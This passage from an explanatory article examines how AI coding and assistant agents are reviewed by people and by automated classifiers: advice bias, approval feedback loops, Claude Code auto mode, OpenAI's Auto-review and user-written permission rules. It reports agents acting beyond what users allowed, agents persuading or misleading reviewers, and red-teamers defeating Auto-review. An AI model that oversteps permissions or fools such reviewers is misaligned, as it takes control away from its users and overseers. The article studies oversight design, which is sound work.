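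The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the agent's preference determined a share $f$ of the choices and the rest split evenly regardless of it, then $f + (1-f)/2 = 0.86$, so $f$ is 72%. This matches the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdagdelen and colleagues report. Even when analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched in 60% of cases.

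The agent also favoured a randomly chosen final recommendation, which had a smaller effect of 17 points that was not statistically significant. But the four choices of method largely determined the conclusion. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been sincere, since people can be persuaded by an argument and then forget where it came from. In an older experiment described in The Transmitter, a manipulated listing price swayed estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the estate agents mostly denied being influenced,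 while the students admitted it.

So training on stated reasons would not have protected a learned reviewer here, because the reviewer would have learned the old agent's arguments as if they were the experts' own.

Both options were always defensible in this trial, so following the agent was not a mistake. The choice becomes harmful when someone later treats it as an independent opinion. The trial covered only one task and used synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

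The agent had also been told to take a side, which ordinary agents are not. But ordinary agents have leanings anyway. KIberblick reports that, without assigned sides, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A constant leaning would damage review records more than random choices would, because the effects of random choices tend to cancel out across many people.

### How advice becomes a training label

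Here is how that influence could build up at the payment company, whose system defers when its confidence is below 75%. Suppose that for one type of suspicious purchase, reviewers judging alone would block half. The current system recommends blocking 60%, and its recommendation settles 72% of the decisions, as in the analyst trial. The reviewers then block

$$0.72 \times 60\% + 0.28 \times 50\% \approx 57\%.$$

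A new model trains on these records. "Block" is slightly more common, so the model recommends it for every purchase of this type, with 57% confidence.

| Model | Recommends blocking | Confidence | Who decides | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | Low | Reviewers | 57% |
| Second | 100% | 57% | Reviewers | 86% |
| Third | 100% | 86% | The system alone | 100% |

The third model's confidence exceeds the threshold, so reviewers no longer see these purchases and the records gain no new human decisions. The reviewers' own opinions were evenly split throughout.

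The loop ends this way only if the recommendations settle more than half of the decisions. If they settled only 40%, the second model would bring the share blocked to 70%, and reviewers would keep seeing the cases instead of the third model taking over. The outcome also depends on each model turning a narrow majority into the same recommendation for every case. If the system instead recommended blocking in the same proportion as the records, the share would drift back towards half.

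The 72% comes from choices between two defensible methods, and staff who can phone a cardholder probably follow advice less often. Neither of Anthropic's experiments trained a new model on the decisions it collected, so we can't tell from them how fast such a loop would run. Systems that learn from individual permission decisions, such as Hedwig, could develop a similar loop, because each habitual approval makes it more likely that the next change will go through without a permission request.

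### Judging actions by rules and requests

An automated reviewer can check a proposed action against written rules and the user's request instead of learning from past approvals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how an early version of the feature did this. Edits inside the project folder and commands that only read files went ahead unchecked. For most other actions, a language model applied more than twenty prohibitions on actions such as irreversibly destroying data or sending internal data outside the company. It then considered a short list of exceptions and what the user had said.

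The rules on user intent were strict. A request to "clean up old branches" did not authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. A remark like "can we fix this?" counted as a question, not an instruction.

The classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. In its tests, including this material made the classifier less accurate. The analysts had no such protection from the agent's arguments. Automated reviewers need it, since *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that AI judges with access to the evidence collected it correctly but then reinterpreted it to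 fit a verdict hinted at in their instructions.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can act freely inside a sandbox, an enclosed part of the computer, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a second AI agent, Auto-review, that gives or refuses this approval in the user's place. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to Auto-review, which approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stops to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

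Cursor, which makes another coding tool, also uses a small model to judge whether an agent's next action fits the user's intent.

| | Auto mode, early version | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer sees | User's messages, agent's commands | Also the agent's visible messages and the commands' results |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.4% of 10,000 harmless actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
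| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of synthetic ones |
| When it stops the agent | 3 refusals in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

"Overeager" here means the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user allowed. The two columns come from different tests, so they don't show which product is safer. With only 52 real cases, auto mode's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected those cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

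In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. A system that learns from past approvals is designed to infer consent from them. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a more cautious approach. A user can overrule a refusal, but this covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can refuse again if the written policy forbids it.

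Trębacz and colleagues treat OpenAI's refusals in ordinary use as harming usability because users had approved those actions. Given the tester study, some of those users were probably wrong to approve them. Auto-review also approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do (99% against 97%), yet it stopped about nine in ten of the synthetic overeager actions. The approval rate therefore can't show whether a reviewer is careful, which has to be tested on cases where the right decision is known.

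Both companies warn against relying on these reviewers completely. In red-teaming, people and AI systems tried to defeat Auto-review and found ways to mislead it. Auto-review also can't see what an agent does inside the sandbox, and an agent that hides its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

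The lender could use the same approach, with its lending policy in place of a user's request. To write the policy down, the lender would have to choose between the 10% and 12.5% cut-offs that different reviewers apply, whereas a model of their decisions would learn a mixture. A written rule would not have replaced the phone call to the translator, though, so files that depend on missing facts would still need a person.

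### When users write the rules

If written rules work for companies, users might also do better by setting their own in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had given it, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

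One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight necessary actions automatically and referred the other ten to them, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Decide every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
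|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for permission per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided everything. It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

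The main problem was people's approvals rather than their rules. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the assistant was already at work, and then approved most of what it proposed. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, a person approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. If this group had approved each kind of action as rarely as the people who decided everything, it would have blocked about 61% of unrequested actions, slightly more than those people did.

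It is unclear why they approved more. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. People were also not assigned to groups entirely at random, because Yan recruited extra people only for the group with its own rules. An unrequested action may also be harmless. All 31 people in that group who were asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight agreed, as many travellers reasonably might.

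Real software would introduce additional errors because it has to work out each tool's category. In a separate test, Yan's program failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked, and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

### Getting independent judgements from people

Automated reviewers still need human judgements for testing, and learned ones also need them for training. The most direct way to keep habitual approval out of those judgements is to record the human reviewer's decision before she sees the recommendation. In the analyst trial, the agent gave its recommendation first in 77% of choices, probably often before the analyst had formed a view.

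At the lender, a reviewer would read the file and enter "grant" or "decline" before seeing the system's recommendation. She could then change her decision. The lender can act on her second decision, which may be better because the system sometimes detects something she missed. But it should train on the first, since the analysts often changed their decisions when the agent's recommendation differed from theirs. This adds little work to a twenty-minute loan review but would be impractical for hundreds of small commands a day.

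The lender could also measure the influence by hiding the recommendation on 100 randomly chosen files out of its 1,000 deferrals. Suppose reviewers override 10% of the recommendations they see, but disagree with the system on 30% of the files with hidden recommendations. Showing the recommendation then lowers disagreement by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 29. Even a hidden recommendation may have some influence, because someone who has used the system for a year can guess what it would recommend for a freelancer.

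Planted test cases instead measure whether reviewers notice known errors. The lender might mix 50 invented files with forged payslips into the thousand real ones, which would add about 17 hours of review. If the reviewers caught 40, their catch rate would be 80%, with an interval of about 67% to 89%. Entering that rate in the formula for approvals would show how strong their approvals are as evidence that a payslip is genuine. Five planted files per reviewer are too few to compare individuals, and results on obvious forgeries would reveal little about how well reviewers catch subtle ones. Planted cases also can't detect the kind of influence found in the analyst trial, where neither option was wrong.

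A third remedy is to ask people fewer but more important questions. Anthropic explains that in Plan Mode, Claude Code shows the user a plan for the whole task before it starts, so that one review replaces many small ones. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests they read the plans, although some rejections may mean only that the user wanted to add something. OpenAI similarly advises companies to first give the agent narrow standing permissions for routine safe work, so that fewer trivial requests need a review.

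Asking users fewer questions doesn't guarantee that they will answer more carefully. In Yan's study, participants who had their own rules answered about 11 requests instead of 18 and still approved more of the unrequested actions. Approving or rejecting a whole plan also gives a learner only one label for dozens of actions, and a rejection doesn't show which step was wrong unless the user edits the plan or gives a reason.

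Some researchers argue that companies should improve the conditions under which people review, as well as the records. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) maintain that agents require more than a human in the loop. They discuss auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens and steering it, drawing partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users can recognise a mistake and step in before its effects spread, according to *The Limits of Human Oversight in the Age of AI Agents*, the Internet Society's announcement of a discussion of the primer.

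On this view, the testers' 13.6% catch rate reflects the design of the permission prompt as well as the people who clicked it. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, and those who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were out of bounds, while each tester saw a single dangerous command. But they suggest that people's catch rates depend heavily on the task. Anthropic compared its classifier with unaided testers. A better test of the case for supporting reviewers would include people given plainer descriptions, fewer requests and a warning from the classifier.

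Support can't mean that people read everything AI agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour of employee work. Reading all their agents' output would take even the company's non-technical staff half the working week.

### Automated review and the duty of human oversight

An automated reviewer can't replace people where the law requires them to decide a case themselves, as with remote biometric matches. Article 14 doesn't require this of lenders, so even after it begins to apply in December 2027, the lender could probably let an automated reviewer decide many of its deferred files. That reviewer would not count as human oversight, so people would still have to supervise both it and the original model. EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions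 that seriously affect someone, which can include refusing a loan. Most coding agents are outside the high-risk category, so the companies that make them have more freedom to replace a user's approval with an automated reviewer's.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that a regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell when to do so. According to KIberblick, the analyst trial's researchers concluded that it weakens the case for treating a signature on a recommendation as proof of independent judgement, as organisations often do. A lender that had only a log of approvals would struggle to show that its oversight was effective. Results from planted files and hidden recommendations would be better evidence.

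If the lender automates the reviews, it should keep running random audits in which people decide before seeing either machine's answer. The next model would then have some labels that the current one did not influence.
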